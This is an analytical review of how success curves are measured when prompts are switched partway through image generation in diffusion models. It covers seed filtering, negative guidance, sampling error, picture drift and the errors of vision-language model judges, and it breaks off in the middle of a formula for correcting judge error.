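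Late interventions sometimes leave the picture unchanged and sometimes alter it. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports an experiment on FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast model that takes four steps, with the prompt "A cat, watercolor painting". Suppressing the network's internal features for watercolour during the first two steps removed the style, while suppressing them during the last two left the picture visually identical. This experiment used only one prompt and intervened inside the network instead of changing the wording. By contrast, some of Olearo and colleagues' late switches produced drawing-like pictures. A low success rate is therefore reliable evidence that the concept seldom appeared, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the picture.

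On their project page, Sammani and colleagues recommend success rates of 50% to 70% for editing because higher rates start to compromise the original picture. In the paper, they say that this range gives the best balance on all their measures. But similarity to the base picture falls steadily down the table while the match with the concept prompt rises steadily. The recommended range is therefore a judgement about how much of the original picture a user will give up for a stronger edit, and someone who cares more about the edit could reasonably switch at τ90.

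### Is a steep curve less sensitive to timing?

A smaller W means a sharper transition by definition. Between the two crossing times, it also makes success more sensitive to when the prompt is switched, because the success rate climbs the same 20 points over a shorter distance. Sammani and colleagues agree that a smaller W means a sharper transition, but they also call it "less timing-fragile", which is wrong for switches between those times.

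Switching one step too late lowers the success rate more when the curve is steeper. Suppose two invented concepts both have τ50 = 0.50, but one has W = 0.04 and the other has W = 0.10, and both curves are straight between 50% and 70%. On a model with 50 steps, each step covers 0.02 of τ, so a user who aims for 60% and switches one step late gets 50% with the first concept and 56% with the second. The paper's average crossing times for accessories give a change of about 3.3 percentage points per step in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4.4 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has the steeper curve.

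The steeper curve is easier to use in one respect. Switching at τ = 0.54, two steps earlier than τ50, already gives 70% success for the first concept but only 58% for the second. When W is small, the last moments lie close together, so a small margin covers many more seeds. This makes it easier to find one switching time that suits most seeds, provided the user switches no later than that.

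## Mountains in a landscape: seeds that already contain the concept

Stable Diffusion 2.1 often draws mountains when the prompt is only "a realistic photo of a landscape". Sammani and colleagues generated images from this prompt with 1,000 seeds and had the judge check each image for a range of concepts. Mountains are their example of a concept that the model draws too often whatever the prompt, and they also mention glasses that appear on a face when the prompt doesn't include them. If a seed gives a mountain under the base prompt, we learn very little from switching to a prompt that includes a mountain, because the judge would have answered yes without the switch.

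### How much these seeds raise the curve

Suppose a share p of all seeds show a mountain under the base prompt and still show one after the switch. Write C_f(τ) for the success rate among the other seeds. The success rate over all seeds is then

C_all(τ) = p + (1 − p) · C_f(τ)

which is higher than C_f by p · (1 − C_f). The excess is largest where few of the other seeds succeed, which means at late switching times (low τ). At τ = 0 it equals p. By the time 90% of the other seeds succeed, it has shrunk to a tenth of p.

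The crossing times depend only on this late part of the curve. The table, calculated here from the formula, gives the success rate among the other seeds at which the combined curve reaches 50% or 70%.

| Seeds that already show the concept | Rate needed among the others for 50% overall | Rate needed among the others for 70% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 17% | 50% |
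| 60% | 0% | 25% |

In the invented example of the old person, the ten seeds gave a τ50 of 0.50 and a τ70 of 0.60. If those seeds represented the 60% without the concept, and the other 40% had it from the start, τ50 would fall to 0.40 and τ70 to 0.50. If 60% of seeds already had the concept, the curve would never drop below 50%, so τ50 would be 0, as if a user could add the concept after the last step.

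### Filter first, then push away

Sammani and colleagues use the seed filter to remove these seeds before measuring anything. If too few remain, they also make the base pictures with negative guidance, using the concept as the negative prompt. They chose this over writing "no mountains" into the base prompt because earlier work had found words such as "no" and "not" ineffective.

Sammani and colleagues also keep the filter because negative guidance alone was unreliable. They cite *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) for the same point, a paper that proposes another way to steer a model away from something. Combining the filter with negative guidance worked best, and they used both in their main experiments. They don't report how many seeds they discarded for each concept, what counted as too few, or which of the roughly 800 concept descriptions needed the negative prompt.

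The filter corrects the late end of the curve, which now falls to zero at τ = 0, but the curve then describes only the seeds that passed the filter. The same judge does the filtering and the scoring, so the rate at τ = 0 would be zero even if the judge had missed some mountains.

### The seeds that remain

A landscape without mountains may come from unusual noise. Several papers treat it as established that the starting noise affects a picture's content as well as its layout. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises produce pictures that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it under strong guidance. According to *Golden RPG* (2026), a deterministic sampler's result depends heavily on the starting noise, and some seeds are systematically better for a given prompt. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) adds that the noises that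 suit a prompt often lie in small, scattered regions of the noise space.

The effect can be local. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes an earlier finding that certain patches of noise are more likely to turn into specific concepts. In that earlier work, researchers could edit a picture by swapping patches of its starting noise, which is better evidence of a causal effect than comparing good and bad seeds.

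So the seeds that survive the filter are probably those whose noise leads away from mountains, and the switch to a mountain prompt may have to happen earlier to work on them. This is an inference from findings about how well a picture matches its prompt, not about what happens after a switch. A simple test would be to run both the kept and the discarded seeds with the mountain prompt from the first step. If the kept seeds fail more often, the filter has selected difficult ones.

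Filtering out seeds that already show the concept matters more when the concept is common. Under the same assumption as before, each seed has a last moment at which a switch still works, and this moment is 0 for a seed that shows a mountain without any switch. Suppose we order 1,000 seeds from easiest to hardest. For a concept that never appears unprompted, such as a camel in a living room, the filter removes no seeds, and τ50 is the last moment of about the 500th seed. If 900 of the 1,000 landscapes already contain a mountain (an invented figure), the filter removes the first 900 seeds, and τ50 for "mountain" becomes the last moment of about the 950th.

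Comparing the two crossing times then means comparing an average seed for camels with an extreme seed for mountains. The model could therefore appear to need the word "mountain" earlier than "camel" even if it draws mountains far more easily.

The filtered curve is the right one for editing, because someone who wants to add a mountain to a flat landscape only cares about seeds that give flat landscapes. Using filtered curves to rank concepts by how early the model settles them is a problem, because the filter removes a different share of seeds for each concept.

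### What negative guidance adds

Filtering only selects among pictures that the model would have made anyway, whereas negative guidance changes the pictures. With negative guidance, the program steers away from mountains in the first phase, instead of generating an ordinary landscape, before it switches to a landscape with a mountain.

Later switches come after more steering. In a 50-step model, a switch at τ = 0.8 comes after 10 steps of negative guidance and a switch at τ = 0.3 comes after 35. Late switches therefore start from a latent pushed further from the concept, which should lower the late part of the curve. The effect also differs between concepts, even at the same guidance strength, because the negative prompt may change the network's prediction a lot for "mountain" and only a little for "earring".

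Sammani and colleagues write that the negative prompt discourages the concept "during generation with" the base prompt. That suggests the negative prompt stops at the switch, but they don't say so explicitly, and only their published code can show whether it does. If it stayed active after the switch, each step would push the image both toward and away from a mountain, and the crossing time would depend on which push was stronger.

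Stopping negative guidance at the switch is the more sensible design, but then the guidance ends at the same moment the new prompt arrives. In the worked example with glasses, negative guidance lowered one number in the prediction from 0.70 to 0.46. Turning it off would bring the number back to 0.70 without any change to the base prompt. In a landscape, the mountains might also return once the program stopped steering away from them. The judge would answer yes, and the image would be counted in the success curve as an effect of the word "mountain", even though the word "landscape" had produced the mountains.

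The seed filter can't catch this if the program makes the filter's pictures with negative guidance on throughout. Such a picture may have no mountain only because the guidance never stopped. The missing control is a second run for each switching time that ends the negative guidance at the same step but keeps the base prompt. Its success rate would be the proper baseline for that switching time. At τ = 1, this run produces an ordinary landscape, so its success rate is the share of the chosen seeds that produce mountains without a prompt for them, which could be high.

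*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) warns that applying a negative prompt too early may distort the original structure of the image. It recommends introducing it in the middle of generation, which worked very well in its experiments. That advice is hard to follow here, because if the switch comes at τ = 0.8, a negative prompt that starts at τ = 0.6 never runs. Keeping mountains out before an early switch requires using the negative prompt in the steps where it may disturb the layout, so the base picture may differ from an ordinary landscape in more than its lack of mountains.

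We don't know how large these effects are, and a few additions to each published curve would show it:

- the number of seeds tried and the number discarded;
- whether the base phase used a negative prompt, and at what strength;
- the curve for all seeds, without filtering or negative guidance, beside the filtered one;
- the floor of each curve, including the run that only turns negative guidance off.

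The unfiltered curve also tests the formula for C_all. If the two curves fit the formula, with p as the measured floor, the discarded seeds still produced mountains after the switch. If the unfiltered curve is lower than the formula predicts, the concept prompt must have removed some mountains that the base prompt would have produced, which a filtered curve can't show.

### Why 100 seeds

Even with a perfect filter, 100 seeds are only a sample. To choose that number, Sammani and colleagues ran the full procedure on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for selected concepts with 1,000 seeds. They then drew smaller samples from the 1,000, with 100 resamplings, and computed the average curve and its variance. They counted a sample size as stable for a concept when the variance was low and the average curve agreed with those from larger samples. Few more concepts became stable beyond 100 seeds, so they used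 100.

The result depends on how low the variance had to be, and they give no figure for this. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 seeds, 2.5 with 400 and 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many seeds at any sample size, so 100 is not a natural cutoff. The test also used the height of the curve, while the comparisons between concepts and models use the crossing times.

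For the height, Sammani and colleagues draw 95% Wilson intervals around the curves of single prompt pairs. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true success rate, based on the rate p̂ seen in n seeds:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 50 successes in 100 seeds, it runs from 0.40 to 0.60, and for 70 successes from 0.60 to 0.78. The two ranges nearly touch, although 50% and 70% are supposed to stand for a coin flip and a reliable edit.

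The resulting error in τ50 depends on the slope of the curve, and is larger when the curve is flatter. For accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average τ50 is 0.53 and the average τ70 is 0.62, so the success rate rises by 0.2 over 0.09 of τ. An error of about 0.096 in the success rate then becomes an error of 0.096 × 0.09 / 0.2, or about ±0.04, in τ50, which is two of the model's 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same rise takes 0.12 of τ, so the error is closer to ±0.06. (These figures and those in the rest of this section were calculated for this report.)

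The band width W is even less certain, because only about 20 of the 100 seeds fall between the two crossing times. Another sample of 100 could easily have 12 to 28 seeds between those times. For a single prompt pair with a W of 0.09, this gives an interval of roughly 0.055 to 0.125, which includes the average of 0.12 for accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Averages over a whole subcategory are more reliable, because errors in different prompt pairs partly cancel if each pair has its own seeds. If all the pairs shared the same seeds, their errors would tend to go in the same direction and cancel less. But separate seeds also widen the reported spread between pairs by chance. For accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the standard deviation across pairs is 0.05 for τ50 and 0.03 for τ70. Sampling 100 seeds would by itself produce about 0.02 in each. Variances add, so chance would explain about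 a fifth of the variance in τ50 and nearly half of it in τ70. Some of what looks like an effect of the concept or its context would then come from the choice of seeds.

### Smooth curves from reused seeds

The curve looks smooth despite errors of ten percentage points because the program reuses the same 100 seeds at every switching time. Between neighbouring steps, the success rate for accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5 rises by about 4.4 points, so only four or five seeds change outcome and the other 95 or so have the same outcome at both steps. This rise varies by about 2 points from one sample of seeds to another.

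With fresh seeds at every step, it would vary by about 7 points. The measured curve would fall from one step to the next about a quarter of the time, even if the true curve rose throughout, so readers could see how uncertain it was. With reused seeds, an unlucky sample shifts a whole stretch of the curve up or down, and the curve stays smooth. If every seed has a single last moment, the measured curve can't fall, even with only ten seeds. So the steady rise that Sammani and colleagues report for every subcategory and model isn't evidence that 100 seeds are enough.

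Reusing seeds is still the better design, because comparing each seed with itself makes the estimated difference between two switching times much more precise. The Wilson intervals are also correct for each point taken alone. But neighbouring points don't independently confirm each other, and the curve's smoothness isn't evidence that it is accurate.

The usual remedy is to resample whole seeds. A program draws 100 seeds at random from the 100 in the experiment, allowing repeats, and keeps each seed's answers at all the switching times together. It computes τ50 and W from the resulting curve, then repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the values gives an interval for each number without assuming a slope. This method needs no new pictures, only the individual yes and no answers. For the concepts in their seed test, Sammani and colleagues could do better by drawing many separate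 samples of 100 from the 1,000 seeds they already ran.

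## An animal in a park: changes in wording and in the rest of the picture

In some of their animal tests, Sammani and colleagues start with a prompt for a park and then switch to one that also names an animal, such as a horse. They write that the switch "serves to isolate the effect of introducing a specific concept". But naming the horse also makes the prompt longer, and the model may redraw the trees, the light and the camera angle while it adds the animal. Prompt drift is every change the switch causes in the picture other than adding the tested concept. To measure it, we need to know how much the wording by itself affects the picture, and how much of the original park remains after a successful switch.

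### What else differs between the two prompts

The word "person" comes sixth in "a realistic photo of a person" and seventh in "a realistic photo of an old person", where "a" has also become "an". Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes text from left to right, so even one added word changes the vectors of all the tokens after it, including the end-of-text token that Yi and colleagues found so influential.

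The prompts can also imply different compositions. A photo of a park is usually a wide view, while a photo of a horse in a park usually has the horse near the middle and the park as background. A model trained on captioned photographs has probably learned this, so the switch may produce a closer view even though the prompt doesn't mention the camera.

Some changes are unavoidable, because a horse hides the grass behind it and casts a shadow. *ConserveEdit* (2026), which proposes a way to limit drift over repeated edits, separates such changes from unrelated ones. In its example, an edit that replaces a lamp may also change the lamp's shadow or reflection, but not a face or a distant object. By that standard, the horse's shadow is part of the edit, while a new row of trees is drift. The closer camera is harder to classify, because nobody asked for it but the picture might look odd without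 it.

### Five ways to ask for a park

Sammani and colleagues tested whether their curves depend on the wording. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they used five versions of the base prompt for each of three subcategories: animals in a park, handmade objects in an empty scene, and actions by a person. GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases, and the concept prompts changed to match. For the park, the versions were "an image of", "a photo of", "a visual depicting", "a detailed view of" and "a realistic photo of" a park. The curves kept their overall shape, though their levels shifted slightly.

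This is reasonable evidence that the general shape doesn't depend on a phrase like "a realistic photo". It's weaker evidence about the crossing times, because the paper doesn't give the size of the shifts and small ones can matter. Given the slope of the accessories curve for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a shift of 8 percentage points would move τ50 by about 0.05 (calculated here). That is as large as the τ50 gap the paper reports between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL for accessories.

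Each curve also averages all the concepts in its subcategory. If one wording made horses easier to add and cats harder, the average might not change. The test covers three of the paper's 17 subcategories and leaves out style, weather and season, which change the whole picture. It also covers only one model, whose single text encoder may respond to wording differently from the two in SDXL.

Several of the paraphrases aren't neutral:

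- "An illustration of a person" asks for a different style, and style is one of the concepts that the paper tests elsewhere.
- "A detailed view of a park" suggests a closer view than "a photo of a park".
- "A high-resolution image depicting a human figure without any explicit activity" is much longer than the others and tries to exclude an action by negation, a kind of wording that Sammani and colleagues reject as ineffective when they discuss seed filtering.

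If the curves stay similar despite such differences, they are more robust than a strict paraphrase test would show. But when a level shifts, we can't tell whether the wording or the meaning caused it.

The larger gap is in the design. Each version changes the base prompt and the concept prompt together, so every switch still adds the concept. Sammani and colleagues never switch from one paraphrase to another without also adding the concept. Such a sham switch would show what a change of wording does by itself.

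### Rewording without a new concept

Other researchers have found that rewording a prompt midway can change the picture considerably. *PromptSMC* (Lian, Zhao and Schön, 2026) uses this effect to make pictures match their prompts better. It generates four pictures in parallel with a deterministic sampler. Every five steps between steps 10 and 40 of 50 (τ = 0.8 to 0.2), it tends to copy the latents that look most promising and drop the others. Two copies with the same prompt would end as the same picture, so a language model rewords the prompt for the extra copies, with instructions to keep the objects, counts, colours and positions. The copies then develop differently from the same unfinished latent.

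They scored the results on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that tests whether the right objects appear in the right numbers, colours and places. On FLUX.1-dev, copying without rewording scored 0.70 and copying with rewording scored 0.77. On Stable Diffusion 3, the scores were 0.76 and 0.79. Rewording therefore affects whether requested content appears, which a success curve also measures. But the program keeps choosing the better candidates, so a random paraphrase may not help on average.

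The timing of the rewording matters too. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) used FLUX.2 Klein 4B, which edits a photograph according to a written instruction. They replaced the instruction with an improved wording for part of the 50 steps and evaluated the edits on GEdit, a benchmark of real users' requests in which a judge scores each edit out of 10.

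| Steps with the improved wording | Approximate τ | GEdit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.11 |
| First 10 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 7.54 |
| 25 to 35 | 0.5 to 0.3 | 7.16 |
| 35 to 45 | 0.3 to 0.1 | 7.09 |
| All 50 | 1.0 to 0 | 7.54 |

Improving the wording only for the first ten steps helped as much as improving it throughout, while later changes made almost no difference. The standard deviation of the score without rewording was 0.04 over three seeds. If prompt switching works the same way, wording should mainly affect the early part of the success curve, at high τ. The comparison isn't exact, because the editor also receives the original photograph at every step, and an improved instruction isn't a neutral paraphrase.

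Neutral paraphrases are hard to write. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) tested ten wordings for a cat on a wooden table, using the same ten starting noises for each. The task was to run generation backwards from a picture and then reproduce it, with the match measured in decibels (higher is closer). "A cat seated on the surface of a wooden table" scored 54, and "a cat positioned on top of a brown wooden table" scored 30. The second wording adds a colour, so some of the gap may come from the word "brown" rather than the phrasing.

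### What a sham switch would add to the success curve

Rewording matters most for concepts that the model often draws unprompted. In the landscape example, the seed filter keeps only seeds that give no mountain under the exact base prompt. If the program rewords that prompt at the start, each of those seeds gives a somewhat different landscape, and some will probably have mountains. Switching to the mountain prompt also changes the wording, so it can produce a mountain in this way as well as by naming one.

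Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 seeds are kept and the prompt is switched early. A mountain appears for 80 seeds with the concept prompt and for 25 with a sham prompt, so naming the mountain raised the success rate by 55 percentage points rather than 80. Late in generation, the sham rate should fall towards zero because rewording hardly changes a nearly finished picture. For a horse in a park, the sham rate should be close to zero throughout, since few parks contain horses. Subtracting the sham rate would therefore lower the early part of the curve for common concepts and leave it almost unchanged for rare ones, which matters when comparing the two.

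### How much of the picture changes

The editing test by Sammani and colleagues also measures drift. They ran it on SDXL, with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds per pair, to compare prompt switching with two other editing methods.

Besides similarity to the base picture and match with the concept prompt, they reported a directional score, which compares the change in the picture with the change in the text. Each of the three scores is the cosine of the angle between two CLIP vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

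*FlowSlider* (2026), which uses the same kind of directional score for another editing method, writes it as

CLIP_dir = (Δ_img · Δ_txt) / (‖Δ_img‖ · ‖Δ_txt‖)

where Δ_img is the vector of the edited picture minus that of the original, and Δ_txt is the vector of the new prompt minus that of the old one. The score depends on the direction of the change and not on its size.

| Method | Similarity to base picture | Match with concept prompt | Directional score |
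|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.8666 | 0.2215 | 0.0979 |
| Stable Flow | 0.8324 | 0.2152 | 0.0631 |
| Switch at τ30 | 0.9343 | 0.2125 | 0.1014 |
| Switch at τ50 | 0.8885 | 0.2236 | 0.1387 |
| Switch at τ60 | 0.8625 | 0.2289 | 0.1531 |
| Switch at τ70 | 0.8353 | 0.2341 | 0.1678 |
| Switch at τ90 | 0.7679 | 0.2449 | 0.1963 |

As the switch moves earlier, from τ30 to τ90, similarity to the base picture falls from 0.934 to 0.768 and the directional score nearly doubles.

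As we have seen, similarity could fall mainly because fewer edits fail when the switch comes earlier. The directional score could rise for the same reason, since about 70% of the edits fail at τ30 and about 10% at τ90. If every failed edit scored 0, the successful ones would have to average 0.34 at τ30 and only 0.22 at τ90, so successful late edits would follow the intended change more closely than early ones. If failed edits scored about 0.05, the successful ones would average about 0.21 at both times. (We calculated these figures for this report.) The rising average therefore isn't evidence that an early edit follows the intended change more closely than a late one.

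### Two kinds of success

After a switch at τ = 1, the result is a new picture of a horse in a park, drawn entirely from the concept prompt. It resembles the original park only as far as the same starting noise leads both prompts to similar pictures. A switch at τ = 0.4 comes after the base prompt has controlled 60% of the steps, so the result is an edit in which the horse has to fit into a park that is already largely there. Both results count as 1 because the judge's question is "Is there a horse in the image?"

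A high success rate near τ = 1 shows that the model can draw a horse in some park. Only success at lower τ, later in generation, shows that a horse could still enter a particular park. The success curve does not measure whether the rest of the picture changes, although Sammani and colleagues write that it identifies when a concept can change "without disrupting unrelated content".

The published averages fit either a small or a large difference between successful edits at τ30 and at τ90, depending on how closely the failed edits resemble their base pictures. If the failures are identical to their base pictures, the successes have nearly the same similarity at τ30 as at τ90, as in the earlier calculation. If the failures average a similarity of 0.95 instead, the successes average 0.90 at τ30 and 0.75 at τ90.

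The numbers also lack a reference point. Two photos of different people in different parks may have fairly similar CLIP vectors because both show a person in a park. If such pairs typically score 0.75, then 0.768 means that almost nothing specific to the original is left, but if they typically score 0.5, a good deal has survived. Comparing base pictures from different seeds would show which is the case without generating any new pictures.

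Troeshestova and colleagues provide clearer evidence of the trade-off, with a different kind of switch. Partway through an edit, they removed the original photograph and let the model finish from a written description of the target scene. Doing this at step 5 of 50 raised the share of correct edits from 73% to 82%, but similarity to the original outside the edited area fell from 0.81 to 0.54 on SSIM, a measure that compares local patterns of pixels. Switching later, at step 15, kept more of the photograph, with a similarity of 0.64, but only 76% of the edits were correct.

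### Did prompt switching beat both baselines?

Sammani and colleagues say that their method outperforms both baselines, NTI+P2P and Stable Flow, on all metrics. NTI+P2P combines null-text inversion, which recovers a starting point for an existing picture, with Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the original generation's attention maps to keep the layout. Stable Flow edits pictures by working on selected layers of the network.

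The claim is true at τ50, where prompt switching has the highest score in all three columns. Its similarity to the base picture falls to 0.8625 at τ60 and 0.8353 at τ70, both below the 0.8666 of NTI+P2P, though it still beats Stable Flow in all three columns at both settings. At τ30, it matches the concept prompt less well than either baseline does. The paper uses τ50 to τ70 as its main comparison range and τ60 for its side-by-side pictures, so the claim fails for most of the settings it is supposed to cover.

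A fairer comparison holds similarity to the original fixed. If we interpolate between τ50 and τ60 to the point where prompt switching has the same similarity as NTI+P2P, it scores about 0.228 for the match with the prompt, against 0.2215 for NTI+P2P, and about 0.151 on direction, against 0.098. So prompt switching does better when both methods preserve the original equally well, at least on these averages, which are given without error margins. The table also shows only one setting for each baseline, although users can adjust how strongly the baselines edit.

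The test also suits prompt switching because the program generated the base pictures and already has their starting noise. Editing a real photograph by switching prompts would first require a method such as null-text inversion to recover a starting point.

### Can CLIP separate drift from the intended change?

Similarity to the base picture isn't enough to judge an edit. Making a person old has to change the face, so even a perfect edit scores below 1, and adding a large animal lowers the score more than adding an earring does. A program that changed nothing would get the highest possible score. *Déjà-VAE* (2026), on consistent editing, makes this point about drift measures in general and reports edit success alongside them.

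The directional score is meant to fill the gap. Sammani and colleagues say that a high value indicates an intended change and not "arbitrary drift", but unintended changes related to the new word could also raise the score. Suppose that adding a horse also turns a city park into a meadow with a fence. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, in which horses and meadows often appear together, so the meadow may move the picture's vector in the same direction as the word "horse" and raise the score.

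Low directional scores are also hard to interpret, because CLIP's picture and text vectors don't line up closely even for a good match. The middle column of the table shows a score of only 0.245 at τ90, where about nine in ten edits succeed. The directional score at τ90 is 0.196, which corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees between the change in the picture and the change in the text. Almost all of the picture's change is therefore in other directions, but that doesn't mean almost all of it is drift.

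Comparisons with human ratings also suggest caution. *EditCLIP* (2025) compared CLIP similarity and the directional score with human ratings of edit quality and preservation, and found that measures trained specifically on edits agreed better with people. *ConserveEdit* cites a finding that common measures match experts' preservation scores imperfectly.

For an object such as a horse, it is better to outline the object and compare only the rest of the picture. PIE-Bench, a set of 700 editing tasks that *LOCATEdit* (2025) describes, includes such outlines. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) draws them automatically on both the original and the edited picture and measures the changes outside them. It leaves out changes of style and tone because these have no clear region to outline. Changes to "winter" or "night" have no clear region either. *ACEdit* (2026) notes that when the whole picture is meant to change,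 comparing it with the original can't separate unintended changes from required ones.

Measuring pixels outside the outline can also exaggerate drift. In their main method, Troeshestova and colleagues removed the photograph only for steps 10 to 15 and then restored it. SSIM fell from 0.805 to 0.781. A judge scoring only unrequested changes gave 7.57 out of 10 instead of 7.65, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest that the brief removal shifts objects slightly, which SSIM penalises heavily but a viewer may not notice. They haven't tested either measure against human judgements.

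### Sham switches and a preservation curve

Researchers who study image editors already use something like a sham switch. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave editors prompts that asked for no change and fed each result back in for ten rounds. With FLUX.2 Klein 9B, the average visual distance from the original was then between 0.36 and 0.56, depending on the kind of picture, where 0 means identical. These figures come from ten rounds of editing, so they don't predict the drift from a single prompt switch, but the same design can measure it, because any change that follows a request for no change must be drift.

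In the animal-in-a-park example, the base prompt is "a realistic photo of a park". Switching from it to each of three second prompts would separate most of the effects.

| Prompt after the switch | What changes |
|---|---|
| "a photo of a park" | Wording |
| "a realistic photo of a park with a bench" | Wording, length and an added object |
| "a realistic photo of a park with a horse" | The same, but the added object is a horse |

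The judge checks for a horse in every case. The bench prompt has the same number of words as the horse prompt, in the same places, and also adds an object to the park. If both prompts move the trees equally, the movement comes from adding an object, not from horses in particular. For the old person, "an ordinary person" matches "an old person" in length and article, although "ordinary" may itself suggest an age. Matching the length doesn't make the end-of-text tokens equivalent.

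Each of these controls can be run at only six switching times. With 100 seeds per switching time, that takes 600 pictures, compared with 5,000 for a full curve on a 50-step model.

The same pictures would also provide a preservation curve, which shows how much of the original is left at each switching time. It should have separate lines for successes, failures and sham switches, since the published table is ambiguous because it averages successes and failures together. *GIE-Bench* (2025), an image-editing benchmark, already scores the success of an edit separately from the preservation of other content.

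*When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026), a study of edited retinal images, shows what can go wrong without the second measure. It set the strength of the edit by two criteria. The first covered only realism and the success of the edit, while the second also covered whether the picture still showed the same eye. For two of the three editing methods, the second criterion led to a weaker edit, which preserved the eye's identity better with little loss of realism or success. One of these two methods was SDEdit, which partly covers a picture with noise and regenerates it, much as a prompt switch continues from a half-finished latent. When SDEdit's strength was set by the first criterion, human readers more often thought that the edited and original pictures showed different eyes than that they showed the same one.

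For editing, a researcher could combine the two curves by counting a switch as successful only if the horse appears and the park is still recognisable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a horse appears for 30%, 60% and 90% of seeds after switches at τ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and that the park is still recognisable in 90%, 80% and 40% of those successes. The combined rates are 27%, 48% and 36%. Unlike the ordinary success curve, the combined curve has a peak, at τ = 0.5, which is the best time to switch for someone who wants to keep the park.

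## Elegant, creative, art: errors of the judge and curves that never reach 100%

Sammani and colleagues use a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, as their judge. It should easily recognise a horse in a park, but they also drew curves for "elegant", "creative" and "art", and people might disagree about whether an image fits those words.

### The questions and the four judges

Sammani and colleagues wrote one question template for each of their 17 subcategories and inserted the concept into it. The templates for animals, handmade objects and natural objects test whether something is present, as in "Is there a horse in the image?" The other 14 are about a person, a table or the whole scene, for example whether the table is made of glass or the season is winter. Some of these questions only make sense if the main object is in the image. If the table has vanished, the judge still has to answer the question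 about glass, even though it has no right answer.

To check that the results didn't depend on one judge, they also tried Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and SmolVLM-2B. On six animals drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, these three and the 3B judge gave closely matching curves, so they kept the 3B model, which takes less compute to run.

Animals are a favourable test, though. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL 3B averaged 60.8 on questions about whether an object exists and 40.0 on questions about attributes. That benchmark uses several pictures at once, which is harder than judging one, so the gap between the scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

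The four judges agreed less on abstract concepts. For "elegant", "creative" and "art", each tested with one pair of prompts, the three larger models gave similar curves, while SmolVLM-2B's curves were lower and fell more steeply as the switch came later. Sammani and colleagues attribute this to a weaker ability to recognise such qualities. SmolVLM-2B may equally have been stricter and closer to human judgement. The agreement among the larger models doesn't settle this, because they may share the same errors.

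Studies of language models that judge text show that shared mistakes are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles didn't remove the shared errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that hard items can mislead every judge, so some of the shared error may come from the items. Sammani and colleagues suggest averaging several judges to calibrate the curves for abstract concepts, but averaging doesn't remove errors the judges share, whatever their cause.

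### What happens when people check

Sammani and colleagues report no comparison between any of their judges and people. The closest later evidence comes from a test of the 7B version of their judge. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) had 36 annotators label 600 generated pictures, with three people answering the same yes-or-no questions about each one. For the objects and properties that a prompt had asked for, Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered yes in 75.9% of the cases where most annotators did, so it missed about a quarter of what people saw. It answered no in 94.4% of the cases where most annotators didn't answer yes. InternVL3-8B, a judge of similar size, made the opposite error. It answered yes in 97.2% of the cases where most annotators did, but no in only 60.1% of the cases where they didn't.

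The 7B model did worse on properties that the prompt had forbidden. For example, if the prompt asked for "a non-wooden bench" but the picture showed a wooden one, the model should answer yes when asked whether the bench is wooden. It answered correctly in only 51.2% of such cases. These pictures were also harder for people to judge, and the annotators agreed with each other less often.

Other work has found a bias towards yes. According to *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), this bias occurs in many kinds of yes-or-no tasks. *VaPR* (2025) found it in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on a benchmark of deliberately difficult questions. So models from one family can lean towards yes in one test and towards no in another. How researchers extract the answer may contribute to this difference, since Elfatairy and colleagues counted an answer only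 when the model gave it a probability above 0.5. We can't infer the judge's error rates on switched pictures from any of these tests.

*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tested the 3B model itself with questions such as "Is the [object] [attribute]?" about colour, material and state. The model's reading of the picture explained its false yeses better than its usual answer without a real picture did. This suggests that, in prompt switching, false yeses are most likely when the picture contains something close to the concept, as it may after a partly successful switch.

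The judge's error rates may also depend on which model drew the picture. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) measured how well Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.84 for pictures from Nano Banana Pro and 0.58 for pictures from FLUX.2-dev. Qwen3-VL agreed with people about equally well on both. If a judge's errors vary between image models as Gemini-3-Pro's did, they account for part of the difference between two models' success curves.

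### Correcting the curve

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of pictures with the concept that get a yes, and specificity is the share of pictures without it that get a no. The observed success rate is then

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the true rate, a correction that dates from 1978:

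true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

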